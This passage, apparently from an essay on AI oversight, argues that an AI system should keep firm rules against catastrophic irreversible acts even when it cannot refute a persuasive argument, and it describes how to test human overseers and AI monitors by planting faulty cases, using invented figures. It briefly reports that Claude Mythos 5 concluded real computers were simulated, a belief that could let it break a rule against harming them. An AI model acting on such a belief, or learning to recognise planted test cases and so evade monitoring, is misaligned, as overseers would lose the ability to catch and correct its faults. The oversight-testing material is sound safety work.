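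The reason for such a rule is the same as for doubting a very confident output. Suppose an AI system can't refute an argument for a catastrophic act. Suppose also, using invented figures, that such an act is justified in one situation in a million, and that a manipulative user or a reasoning error produces an equally convincing argument in one in a thousand of the others. Even if every justified case comes with a convincing argument, only about one in a thousand convincing arguments is right. The system therefore does better to refuse, even if it hasn't found the flaw.

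A system with a firm rule will refuse even in the rare case where the argument for acting is right, so firm rules are best kept for acts that are almost never justified and that nobody can undo. A rule also works only if the system recognises that it applies. Claude Mythos 5 had concluded that real computers were simulated, and a system in that position could break a rule against harming real computers without noticing. A rule against touching any computer that isn't on a list doesn't require the system to judge which computers are real.

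### Measuring the skill with planted cases

An organisation can test its overseers by mixing faulty scenarios, and surprising ones that really happened, into their ordinary work. Including the real ones prevents an overseer from getting a perfect score by rejecting everything strange. The US warning instruction already counts both kinds of error, as a "false report" or a "mission failure", in which an operator doesn't release a report of a real missile.

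Suppose two overseers each judge 40 faulty scenarios and 40 surprising but true ones. (The results are invented.)

| Overseer | Misses (faulty, accepted) | Wrongful rejections (true, rejected) | Effect of a rejection on the odds of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 24 | multiplied by 1.3 |
| Selective | 14 | 6 | multiplied by 4.3 |

The suspicious overseer catches more faults but also rejects most of the true scenarios, so their rejection is weak evidence that anything is wrong. In the test, this overseer is the better choice only if a miss is more than three times as bad as a wrongful rejection. If one in 20 surprising outputs in real work is faulty, a miss would have to be more than 57 times as bad.

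These scores are rough. An overseer who catches 32 of 40 planted faults has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 65% and 90%. More cases would narrow the range, but planting them too often would make overseers more alert than usual and the results a poor guide to normal work. If an overseer reviews 50 outputs a day and one in 100 is a planted fault, it takes about four months to collect 40 cases.

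Each planted fault should be one the overseer has enough information to catch, or the test will measure luck. Overseers should also record any doubt separately from what they did about it, so that the organisation can tell whether they missed a problem or noticed it and didn't act.

Planted cases can also set off real alarms, as the Soviet radar site's training data did in 1978. US operators announce "exercise, exercise, exercise" before a practice report, but an announcement would spoil a test of whether the overseer can spot a fault. Labeling the planted case can solve this if the label is hidden from the overseer but visible to the people or programs that would carry out the final action.

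The same cases can show which arrangements help. The organisation could randomly choose half of its overseers to write down their expectations first, then compare both error rates between the two groups. It should also compare both groups with having no overseer, which in this test would mean 40 misses and no wrongful rejections. The test also works for an AI monitor, provided it can't recognise the planted cases.
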